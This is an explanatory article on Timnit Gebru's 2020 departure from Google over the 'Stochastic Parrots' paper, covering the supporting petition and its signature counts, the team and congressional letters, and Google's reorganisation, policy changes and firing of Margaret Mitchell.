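# The 2020 petition "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru" and what it changed at Google

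## How Timnit Gebru's employment at Google ended

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social harms of artificial intelligence (AI). From September 2018 she and Margaret Mitchell jointly led the Ethical AI team, about a dozen people in Google's research division. Her employment ended on 2 December 2020, during a dispute over a paper that her managers wanted withdrawn. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. On 3 December, Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group that grew out of a mass walkout in 2018, published a petition in her support, "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru", which thousands of people signed. The strength of their case depends largely on what happened in the two weeks before her employment ended and on how Google normally vetted its researchers' papers.

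### The team and the paper

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, by the Wired journalist Tom Simonite (2021), gives the fullest chronological account. Simonite relies mainly on Gebru's memory and notes for the decisive meetings, and on company statements and mostly anonymous employees for Google's side.

Gebru already had a reputation when she joined Google. She had co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers, and had published Gender Shades with Joy Buolamwini of MIT in early 2018. Gender Shades tested commercial software that guesses the gender of a face in a photo, and found it nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Mitchell, who specialized in software that describes images in words, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and founded the team late the next year. The team mainly did research, but it also got products changed.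 Gmail's Smart Reply feature had defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. It stopped suggesting gendered pronouns after a team member had a quiet chat with an engineer. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to public figures and to sell it only to vetted media customers.

In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell and three other members of the team joined them. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Large language models are programs that learn patterns of language from enormous amounts of text, and Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. The paper contained no new experiments. It surveyed existing work on four risks, as MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* explains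 from a draft:

- Training consumes a great deal of money and electricity. The authors cited a 2019 estimate that training a version of BERT once produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The benefits go mostly to rich organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.
- The training text is too large for anyone to audit, so abusive language gets in, and people with little presence online barely figure in it.
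- Work on ever larger models draws effort away from models that might understand language, or that do well on smaller, curated data.
- Fluent text fools people, which makes the models useful for misinformation.

An academic who saw the submitted version told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

### How Google checked papers before publication

Google researchers needed internal approval before they sent a paper to an outside conference or journal. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters report by Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin, describes the standard review as a check for pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a sensitive topics review, which three employees told Reuters began in June. It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up any of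 dozens of listed subjects, including face analysis, the categorisation of people by race or gender, the oil industry, China, and bias in Google's own services. An internal page explained that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

Reuters found that researchers came under pressure to soften what they had written about the technology in at least three papers. One studied recommendation software, the kind that chooses videos on YouTube. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. The draft had warned of disinformation and political polarisation. The published paper instead describes how such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and it no longer mentions Google products. In a paper on understanding foreign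 languages, researchers toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at the request of company reviewers. The third paper showed that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and a passage on possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law was removed.

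All three papers were published, though, and Gebru expected hers to be too. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) two weeks after her exit that public relations and policy staff had watered down earlier results by objecting to particular wording, and that she thought they might try this again. Reuters could not establish whether her paper went through the sensitive topics review.

### From the order to retract to the exit

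Gebru told Google's communications department about the paper, and she mentioned it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, when he wrote her annual review in October. According to Simonite, he replied, "Definitely not my area of expertise, but would definitely learn from reading it." The paper went into internal review on 7 October and was approved a day later, according to the news outlet Vice. The authors then submitted it to a conference on fairness and technology.

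On Thursday 19 November, Gebru found a meeting in her calendar with about two and a half hours' notice. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, ordered her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls that Kacholia mentioned objections from product leaders and others but was vague about what they were.

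Kacholia then gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to her but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. The document carried no names. By Gebru's recollection and notes, it proposed no specific edits. It criticized the paper for treating topics "casually" and painting too bleak a picture, and it claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Google later explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

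Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page answer, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", and sent it the next day. In it she asked how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia wrote back asking only for confirmation that the authors had withdrawn the paper or removed their names.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the one to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after she had time to make sure her team would not be too destabilised.

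The other email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. Gebru described the order to retract and the confidential feedback, and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". She was equally angry about hiring. About 14% of her organisation's hires that year were women, and she saw no reward for Bengio in having reached 39%. She advised colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference" and to think about outside pressure, such as that from the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had first made technology companies report their diversity figures.

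Kacholia answered on Wednesday 2 December. She wrote that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She cited Gebru's message to the mailing list as a reason, calling parts of it "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on a road trip and had already lost access to her corporate account. She learned that her employment had ended when one of her staff wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

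### Did she resign?

Dean gave Google's case in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer also published. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had said that she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". He concluded, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Later that month, Reuters reported that Google said it had accepted and expedited her resignation.

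VentureBeat (2020) reported that Gebru and Mitchell both denied that Gebru had ever offered to resign. Vice added that Bengio, Gebru's manager, knew of no resignation. It also wrote that under California law, a worker counts as fired if they announce a resignation for a given date and their employer then ends the job at once.

The legal point applies less clearly than it seems to, because Gebru had proposed agreeing on a date and had not named one. Her denial is also hard to take quite literally, since both Simonite and Dean report that she wrote that she would leave if Google refused her terms. But she had offered to leave later, and only on those terms. Google refused them, accepted her departure anyway and chose the date itself, partly because of a different email that it regarded as misconduct. Most people would call that a dismissal, even if she had raised the subject of leaving.

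### Did the paper break the review rules?

Dean complained that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it was then approved and submitted to the conference "instead of awaiting reviewer feedback". A cross-functional team reviewed it only afterwards.

Members of the Ethical AI team answered him on 7 December in a public letter, which Google Walkout for Real Change released. Citing Google's own records of internal reviews, they wrote that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. They added that a subject expert and Bengio had approved the paper in September, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered PubApprove, Google's approval system. (September is hard to reconcile with Vice's date of 7 October. The earlier approval may have been informal, but neither outlet explains the gap.)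 The team also wrote that after the order to retract, Gebru and her co-authors had no written feedback and no chance to revise, although the conference would not need the final text for more than a month.

None of this refutes Dean's factual claims. The two-week rule may well have existed, and the team did not claim to have met it. The 41% figure does undermine the idea that missing the deadline was unusual, though Vice gives neither the period nor the number of papers behind the percentage. By Dean's own account, somebody at Google approved the paper. Lateness might justify a late review, but it cannot explain the order, because a late review can still end in a request for changes.

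### Was the scholarship deficient?

Dean wrote that the paper fell short of Google's "bar for publication" because its authors had left out a good deal of work that bore on their argument. For example, he said it discussed the environmental cost of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent research on reducing it. He said Google aimed for a review process that could rival those of peer-reviewed journals.

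The draft had 128 references. MIT Technology Review found that it did mention several efforts to shrink models, reduce the computation they required and measure their bias. Gebru and her co-authors argued that these efforts had not gone far enough, so part of the dispute was over how much weight such work deserved. Bender said she was very open to adding references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures and "never for the quality of the literature review".

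The conference's reviewers then accepted the paper. Their acceptance shows that outside specialists thought the work fit to publish, though Dean may still have been right about some omissions, since reviewers often pass papers with gaps and ask for repairs. Many researchers pointed out to Simonite that complaints about citations normally end in a revised draft. Dean's objections also differ from those Gebru noted down on Thanksgiving Day, which were about tone and Google's own products. If missing literature was the main problem, it is odd that nobody gave the authors a list of what to add.

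### Later statements and what remains unknown

Google has not changed its account, according to the available record. Simonite noted in June 2021 that the company still maintained that Gebru had resigned. A month earlier, Dean had conceded to the news site CNET that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics, but this concession did not change his account of the events.

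Gebru has written a memoir, but it is not out yet, so it cannot help settle how her employment ended. A bookshop listing, Kindred Stories' *AFROTECH*, gives 16 February 2027 as the American on-sale date, and the British edition, Verso Books' *Deep Unlearning*, follows on 2 March. In the publisher's description, the story culminates in her firing for co-authoring the paper, and Democracy Now! introduces her in much the same way in an August interview, *Deep Unlearning* (2026). On her social media profile, Gebru attributes her firing to her writing on the dangers of large language models and to "raising awareness about workplace discrimination". Her account is closer to the documents from 2020, in which Kacholia objected to the mailing-list email as well as to the paper.

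Dean called the decision against the paper one "that Megan and I ultimately made", so the formal responsibility is fairly clear. But the people who wrote the unsigned criticism have not been identified, and Simonite could not establish who first wanted the paper stopped, or why. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she suspected certain vice presidents, whom she did not name, and could not imagine Dean initiating her removal.

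Employees gave Simonite competing explanations. One who had experience of the review process said that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival responsible AI teams that had closer ties to product groups. Nobody has produced a document that shows which explanation is right, or why Google ended Gebru's employment within a day of her offer when the public reaction was easy to foresee.

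## What the petition demanded and who signed it

The public reacted in less than a day. On Thursday 3 December 2020, Google Walkout for Real Change posted the petition on the blogging site Medium, from an account dating from the 2018 walkout. By that evening, more than 200 Google employees and about as many outsiders had signed (NPR, 2020).

It is not clear who was running the group by then. Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee, wrote in his newsletter alphabetworkers that former employees had "almost certainly" organised the petition (*Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, 2020). Silicon UK's *Support Grows For 'Fired' Google AI Expert* attributes the group's Twitter account to both current and former employees. That fits better with the signing process, since Google staff signed through the company's internal network and someone with access to it had to set that up.

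### How people signed and what they risked

According to the instructions Hahne copied out, Google employees signed at "go/stand-with-timnit", a short address that works only inside the company. Everyone else sent an email with their name and affiliation as they wanted them listed, preferably from an institutional address. Such an address is hard to fake, so it gave the organisers an easy way to check that someone signing as a professor was one, and it also tied the signer's employer to the criticism.

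Employees who signed had the most to lose, because they were accusing their employer of racism and censorship on a system that it owned and could presumably inspect. They also had a new reason to worry: on 2 December, the day of Gebru's exit, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, accused Google of illegally firing two employees who had taken part in labour organising. It also accused the company of spying on staff who had looked at a presentation about unions.

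Many signatories who didn't work at Google still needed its goodwill. BBC's *Thousands more back Dr Timnit Gebru over Google 'sacking'* explains that many experts in advanced AI could only get the resources they needed by working with companies such as Google and Facebook. Julien Cornebise of University College London called this "a monopoly of research in this field". Staff at Microsoft, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix also signed, and they had to consider how their own employers might react.

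### The three demands

In angry text around the demands, the organisers wrote that Gebru had faced "defensiveness, racism, gaslighting, research censorship, and now a retaliatory firing". ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'* quotes the passage in which they rejected Google's claim that she had resigned and called her message to the mailing list a "pretext". Paul's *Thousands of Google Employees Back Fired AI Researcher in Open Letter* reports their complaint that Black women made up only 1.6% of Google's employees.

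The demands themselves are much narrower. The group No Tech For Tyrants later quoted them in full in a student pledge, No Tech For Tyrants' *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*:

- Dean, Kacholia and the others involved in the decision should meet the Ethical AI team and explain the process by which leadership "unilaterally" rejected the paper.
- Google should be open with the public, including its users and academic researchers, about the decision to order Gebru and her colleagues to withdraw their work.
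- Google Research should make "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". This meant drastically strengthening its published Research Philosophy, supporting research that furthered Google's AI Principles (the ethical rules it published in 2018), and giving clear guidelines on how it would review research.

The meeting was the easiest demand to grant and to check. But the organisers asked only for an explanation of the process, so managers could have given one without conceding anything. A public account would have been harder for Google to give, because a frank one would have had to cover who wanted the paper stopped and why. The commitment on research mattered most to others at Google who wrote papers. The organisers wrote that the firing had "overthrown a working understanding of what kind of research Google will permit". This demand was also the vaguest. Although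 readers could look for clear guidelines, there was no test for an "unequivocal commitment" and nobody outside Google to apply one.

The petition's biggest omission is a demand that Google reinstate Gebru. The organisers also did not demand that Google apologise to her or stop claiming that she had resigned. They demanded nothing about the hiring or treatment of Black employees, although the surrounding text discusses both at length. They set no deadline and threatened no action if Google refused.

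Hahne thought this a serious weakness. He summed up the demands as "Google, do better" and wanted "more threats with real teeth". He suggested a shareholder lawsuit over management's failure to fix the company's culture, written warnings to students from historically Black colleges, and statements from the members of Congress who represented Google's home district and the one next to it. He was right that the petition put no price on a refusal. (The students' pledge did: those who signed it promised not to work for Google until it met the demands.)

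The demands were mild enough that a person who was unsure whether Gebru had resigned could still think Google owed her team an explanation, and an employee could sign without promising to strike. But signing also meant endorsing the surrounding text, which supports Gebru on both the firing and the paper.

### How many people signed

Reporters recorded the number of signatures as it grew. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) gives the earliest breakdown after the first evening and reports that Google declined to comment on the petition. People of Color in Tech (2020) gave exact figures a week after publication. The Reuters article *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020) gives the number of employees who had signed by mid-month.

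| Date in 2020 | Google employees | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December, evening | over 200 | about the same | NPR |
| 4 December, mid-morning | nearly 600 | about 800 | Kahn |
| 7 December | 1,600 | over 2,600 | VentureBeat |
| 10 December | 2,278 | 3,114 | People of Color in Tech |
| 16 December | over 2,600 | not given | Dastin and Dave |
| Last known count | 2,695 | 4,302 | No Tech For Tyrants |

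In all, 6,997 people signed the petition. About 85% of the Google employees who signed did so within a week, and hardly any signed after mid-December.

The 2,695 Google employees who signed equalled 2.0% of the 135,301 employees that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported on 31 December 2020. Their share of Google's own staff would be slightly higher, since Alphabet's figure also covers its other companies. By comparison, Reuters put the number of workers in the 2018 walkout at 20,000.

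So the petition doesn't show that most of Google's workforce sided with Gebru, or that the other 98% sided with management. Some will have disagreed with the petition, but others may never have heard of it, or may have agreed and kept quiet for the reasons above. The share of Google's researchers who signed would be a more useful figure, because the demands were about research and the review rules governed researchers' work. None of the published counts lists researchers separately.

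Some signatures mattered because of who the signers were. The Stanford Daily's *In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2020) lists Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford computer science professor and a leading scholar of language processing, the subject of the disputed paper. Dean had given scholarly reasons for the order to withdraw it, so support from an expert in that field was awkward for Google, although the signature does not prove that Jurafsky had read the draft. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who directed international policy at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, also signed. So did several scientists at DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Alphabet, which meant that the criticism also came from a second research lab under Google's parent company.

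### The team letter

Gebru's own colleagues asked for much more. On Wednesday 16 December Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist, sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter on behalf of the Ethical AI team. It ran to six pages under the title "The Future of Ethical AI at Google Research", and was also addressed to Dean and Kacholia, according to Computing's *Google's internal fight over Timnit Gebru case escalates*. Bloomberg had the story first, in a report by Eidelson and Bergen (2020), *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. Other reporters soon had copies, and the fullest account is NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020). No single report covers everything, but between them they show that the team wanted Google to:

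- remove Kacholia from the team's chain of management, because she had gone around Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, to dismiss her
- offer Gebru a new position at a higher level than her old one
- have Dean and Kacholia apologise to her
- stop calling her exit a resignation
- explain the dismissal
- make its reviews of staff papers transparent
- commit publicly to the integrity of its research
- investigate how it handled employees' complaints about working conditions
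- put its leaders through racial literacy training
- promise not to punish anyone who had supported Gebru.

The team justified the last point by writing that Google often found ways to "harm and marginalize workers without outright firing them". They also argued that they had to be free to do research that went against Google's short-term interests and its plans for making money. This is a lot to ask of an employer, and the petition's demand for academic freedom only implies it.

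The team was small, and Dastin and Dave could not establish how many of its members had written the letter. Google relied on these few people for its research on AI ethics, and they could stop doing it, which gave them leverage that the petition's thousands of signers lacked. They told Pichai that the work could not continue without "swift and structural changes". That comes closer to a threat than anything in the petition, though the press accounts mention no deadline or planned walkout.

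### Nine members of Congress

On the same day, nine members of Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, wrote to Pichai. The group included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker. Some accounts date the letter to 17 December, but Dastin and Dave reported it on the 16th, as did VentureBeat's *From whistleblower laws to unions*.

The members of Congress raised the potential for bias in large language models, the growing influence of companies over AI research, and Google's lack of diversity, and asked for a concrete plan on each. They also asked to see Google's policy on reviewing research and details of the inquiry into Gebru's exit, which Pichai had promised a week earlier. These requests overlapped with the petition's demands for a public account and clear review rules, and they came from people who could write laws. In 2019, Clarke and Booker had already sponsored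 the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies assess their algorithms for bias.

A company does not have to answer a letter from individual members. Hahne, again in alphabetworkers, thought the letter would work anyway, as a "dilemma action" (*Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, 2020). If Google ignored it, the case for Clarke's bill would be stronger, and if Google replied, it would be accepting that it answers to the government. The claim about replying seems too hopeful, since companies answer politicians' letters all the time and concede very little by doing so.

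### Boycotts and resignations

On 7 December, as AI's largest conference was starting, VentureBeat reported that some computer scientists were refusing to review Google's AI research until the company changed its stance on Gebru. AI conferences rely on volunteer reviewers and cannot accept a paper without them. The refusals could in principle have hurt Google, which contributed more papers to these conferences than any other organisation in the world. But VentureBeat did not report how many people refused, and many AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which makes it hard to single out one company's papers.

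Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who was about to join the University of California, Berkeley, explained at a conference workshop why she would not accept research funding from Google. She said that one person might keep their work separate from its funding, but when many take money from the same funder, the whole field shifts towards what that funder wants. Jasmine McNealy of the University of Florida, who had recently accepted Google money for research on AI ethics, doubted that public universities would ever turn such funding down.

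In late December, HBCU 20x20, a job network for students and graduates of historically Black colleges, ended its partnership with Google. The immediate cause seems to have been April Christina Curley's case, not Gebru's. Curley, a Black diversity recruiter, had just written on Twitter that Google fired her after she repeatedly pushed it to hire qualified Black graduates. Google disputed her account of how she left.

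At least two employees resigned over Gebru's treatment before the February memo. David Baker, an engineering director who worked on user safety, had been at Google for more than 16 years. CNN's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru's exit* (2021) reports that his resignation letter, dated 5 January 2021, gave 19 January as his leaving date. He wrote that her exit had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, tweeted on 3 February that the previous day had been his last. The Next Web's *Google engineers quit after the company fired its star AI ethics researcher* (2021) includes the tweet. He said he left because the treatment of both Gebru and Curley had crossed a red line he wrote down when he took the job: retaliation against a teammate who stood up for something he believed in.

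Two departures are few for a company of that size, and neither man was an AI ethics researcher. But Baker was senior, and giving up a long career there showed far more conviction than signing a petition. He also told CNN that he was exhausted from trying to improve the company's culture, so Gebru's exit may have been the last of several reasons.

### The Alphabet Workers Union

On 4 January 2021, a group of employees launched the Alphabet Workers Union as part of the Communications Workers of America, an established union. Its leaders, Parul Koul and Chewy Shaw, wrote in the New York Times that 226 workers had signed union cards. They listed Gebru's firing among the concerns that executives had dismissed, Good Morning America reported. Gebru had told a conference panel in December 2020 that "some sort of union has to happen".

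Organisers had been secretly preparing the union for about a year, according to CODE-CWA's *Press & Updates*, the news page of the campaign behind it, so they began long before anyone objected to the Stochastic Parrots paper. Gebru's case did not start the union, but it gave the organisers a well-known grievance to launch with. The union was weak at first. It had no right to bargain collectively with Google, according to WHYY's *Google workers launch union to press grievances with executives*, and its 226 members were about a twelfth of the number of employees who had signed the petition.

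## How Google responded, and the firing of Margaret Mitchell

### Pichai's apology and the inquiry

Google's managers first tried to calm their researchers in person. A few days after Gebru's exit, Dean and Kacholia met researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network, an employee group, Fortune later reported. Marian Croak, a Black vice president of engineering, moderated the meeting. It is not clear what Dean and Kacholia explained or how many members of the Ethical AI team attended.

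On Wednesday 9 December 2020, Pichai wrote to the whole company. He said he was sorry that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and made some employees question their place at Google, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). He also committed to supporting independent research, NPR reported. ClickOnDetroit's *Google CEO says company will review AI scholar's abrupt exit* (2020) notes that he did not call the exit a firing or a resignation. He did write that Gebru had "left Google unhappily", which is closer to the company's version than to hers.

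Pichai promised a review of what had happened, covering "everything from de-escalation strategies to new processes" (CNN, *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase*). Gebru took the mention of "de-escalation strategies" as an insult and told Google not to paint her as an "angry Black woman" (CJR, *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert*, 2020). She also pointed out that Pichai had apologised for the reaction and not for what Google had done to her. She was right about that, although he could hardly have admitted wrongdoing on the day he ordered an inquiry into it.

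The inquiry took ten weeks. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Google's legal team ran it with outside lawyers. Google's lawyers had an interest in protecting the company from a lawsuit. The company did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators thought Gebru had resigned, whether they asked who first wanted the paper stopped, or whether they criticised anyone.

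### The reorganisation under Marian Croak

On 18 February 2021, Google put Croak in charge of ten responsible AI teams with about 100 researchers in total, including the Ethical AI team. Kacholia no longer oversaw the Ethical AI team, as its members had requested in the team letter, but Croak still reported to Dean.

Croak had been running site reliability, which keeps Google's services up, and was known for pioneering work on internet telephony. None of her research dealt directly with AI ethics, but she knew about the disputed paper. According to Simonite, Gebru had mentioned it to her in 2020 and Croak had asked for a copy.

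VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers* reports that the team had also asked to keep Samy Bengio as its manager and had warned that companies sometimes use reorganisations to move activists into new reporting lines. Google moved the team away from Bengio anyway, and several members learned of it from the press. The change may not have been a punishment. A person familiar with the matter told VentureBeat that Google had discussed merging the teams before Gebru's exit and that the idea made sense. But Google handled it badly if it hoped to win back researchers who already complained that nobody consulted them.

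In May, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and raise their budget. Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) reported that she gave no timeline. When Tech Brew followed up for *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Google declined to provide figures. "That definitely hasn't happened," said Alex Hanna, who had sent the team letter. She had left Google four months earlier and may have missed some hiring, but Google could have settled the question by providing its staff count.

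### The February memo

On 19 February Dean told staff that the inquiry was over. He wrote that he was sorry and that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity". He acknowledged that Gebru's exit had led some women and Black employees to doubt whether they belonged at Google. Bloomberg noted that he did not apologise to Gebru directly.

The memo came with changes of policy, which Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* lists. Google would:

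- tie the pay of vice presidents and more senior executives partly to diversity and inclusion goals
- add human resources staff who worked on keeping employees (it would double their number, Bloomberg reported)
- follow new procedures when an employee's exit was likely to be sensitive
- simplify the process for publishing research.

The pay rule addressed a complaint in Gebru's last email to colleagues, that managers gained nothing by hiring more women. Simonite thought Google might be quietly conceding Gebru's point. A spokesperson denied that the diversity changes were a response to any particular team. The new exit procedures look more like an admission, because Google probably wouldn't have announced them at the end of this inquiry if it thought Gebru's exit had gone well.

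### New rules for reviewing papers

At a staff meeting the same day, Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* describes a recording of the meeting. Dean had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk. Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting. She added that consultants would assess racial equity in the AI organisation.

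In his memo Dean promised researchers "clearer guidance" on each step of the review and on who was accountable for it. He did not say whether the Ethical AI team could criticise technologies Google used in its own products, the question the Stochastic Parrots paper had raised.

A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would in future need more input from the company's lawyers, product teams and other experts. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* also reports that Dean, in one of his February memos, gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive research.

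Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had co-written the paper on how AI can copy its training material. On 8 February he wrote to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers, which he called "Big Brother stepping in". By his account, the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required him and his co-authors to delete references to Google technology, the finding about copyrighted text, and the words "breach" and "sensitive".

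Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone. It said they had found some legal terms used inaccurately and had edited the paper thoroughly as a result. That could explain the objection to "breach", which has a legal meaning, but not why "concerns" had to become "considerations". Carlini was describing the old system, so his email isn't evidence of how the new one worked, but giving lawyers a permanent role would make such edits more likely.

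Dean told staff that Google wanted research on the environmental impact of technology, but that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and ignore better figures. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same work, though that doesn't show the figure was right.

### The firing of Margaret Mitchell

Gebru's exit left Mitchell as the Ethical AI team's only leader. Mitchell told Bloomberg that she at first hoped Google would put things right, and drafted an apology for Dean to make. She later wrote in an email to the company that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision".

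Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's departure, and she looked for evidence in her corporate Gmail account. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a short program to retrieve notes there about incidents she considered discriminatory.

Google locked Mitchell's account around 19 January 2021. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) quotes the company as saying that its security systems automatically lock accounts when they detect certain risks, and that they had detected an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files" (moved them out of Google's network) and shared them with several external accounts. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses.

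On 19 January Mitchell had also mocked Pichai's plan to meet the leaders of historically Black colleges, tweeting that he could repair the damage to Black women or "try to find more Black people to like you". Google seems to have dated the security alert to the day before, in which case the tweet cannot have caused it.

Mitchell kept criticising Google during the lockout, which lasted about five weeks. According to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, she pinned a document to her Twitter profile that attributed Gebru's firing to racism and sexism. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, hours after Dean's apology. Gebru tweeted that Mitchell had received the news at her personal email address.

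Google said a review of Mitchell's conduct had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* quotes the company's statement that these included removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. She tweeted that her team was "being increasingly punished" for the trauma the firing had caused. During the lockout, the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had said it was "concerned" about retaliation. The National (2021) reported that Hanna accused Google of a double standard. Hanna wrote that the company sheltered abusers, alluding to former executives accused of sexual misconduct, but dismissed people who defended their friends against discrimination.

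Both accounts could be true. Emails about discrimination at work may well contain private information about other employees, and a company has good reason to stop staff from sending it to outside accounts. Mitchell explained why she acted, which does not contradict the charge that she moved the files. But Google has not publicly identified the business-sensitive documents, and Bloomberg's source mentioned only the emails with Gebru.

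Whether this was retaliation depends on how Google would have treated a manager who moved the same files but had never criticised the company. An employee's opinions don't affect an automatic alert, but people at Google chose to dismiss Mitchell when they might have given her a warning. Records of how the company had punished similar breaches would help explain that choice, but it has not published any. The timing is suspicious, since Mitchell was a prominent critic and a union member, but it does not prove retaliation, because she was also under investigation for something that could get an employee fired at any company.

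### Which demands Google met

Google clearly granted only one of the demands in the petition and the team letter, which was to remove Kacholia from the team's management. When VentureBeat asked on 19 February what the company had done about the demands, a spokesperson gave no details. The table is therefore based on Google's actions and announcements.

| Demand | Made in | Outcome | Evidence | Source |
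|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Kacholia meet the team and explain how they rejected the paper | Petition | Partly met | They met researchers, but what they explained is not public | Fortune |
| Account to the public for the order to withdraw the paper | Petition | Not met | Dean criticised the paper, but Google never explained who wanted it stopped and why | Simonite |
| Commit to research integrity and academic freedom | Both | Partly met | Pichai promised support for independent research; Dean left open whether it could target Google's products | NPR, Bloomberg |
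| Give clear rules for reviewing papers (the team wanted them by the end of March 2021) | Both | Partly met | Google promised them by the end of June | Reuters |
| Remove Kacholia from the team's management | Team letter | Met | She stopped overseeing the team in February 2021 | Fortune |
| Keep Bengio as the team's manager | Team letter | Not met | Croak took over the team | VentureBeat |
| Offer Gebru a higher position | Team letter | Not met | She did not return | Bloomberg |
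| Apologise to Gebru | Team letter | Not met | Dean apologised to staff but not to her directly | Bloomberg |
| Stop calling the exit a resignation | Team letter | Not met | Google still did so in June 2021 | Simonite |
| Explain the dismissal | Team letter | Not met | Google withheld the inquiry's findings | Axios |
| Maintain and strengthen the team | Team letter | Unknown | Google promised to double its ethics staff, then gave no figures | Tech Brew |
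| Investigate the handling of complaints about working conditions | Team letter | Unknown | Google planned a racial equity assessment, which may not have covered them | Reuters |
| Train leaders in racial literacy | Team letter | Unknown | No announcement found | None |
| Promise not to punish Gebru's supporters | Team letter | Unknown | No promise found; Google fired Mitchell but gave other grounds | Axios |

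### Protests and departures after 19 February

About a week after Mitchell's firing, the fairness conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper suspended Google as a sponsor. Google had sponsored it every year since it began in 2018. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run its sponsorship, said that keeping Google in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community". VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reports that DeepMind was also a sponsor, so the decision was not a ban on Alphabet's money. Gebru had co-founded the conference and Mitchell helped run its programme, so a protest was unusually likely there, though Ekstrand said Gebru took no part in the decision.

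The conference published the paper in March without any Google authors. An online version lists "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said through her lawyer that Google had ordered her real name removed.

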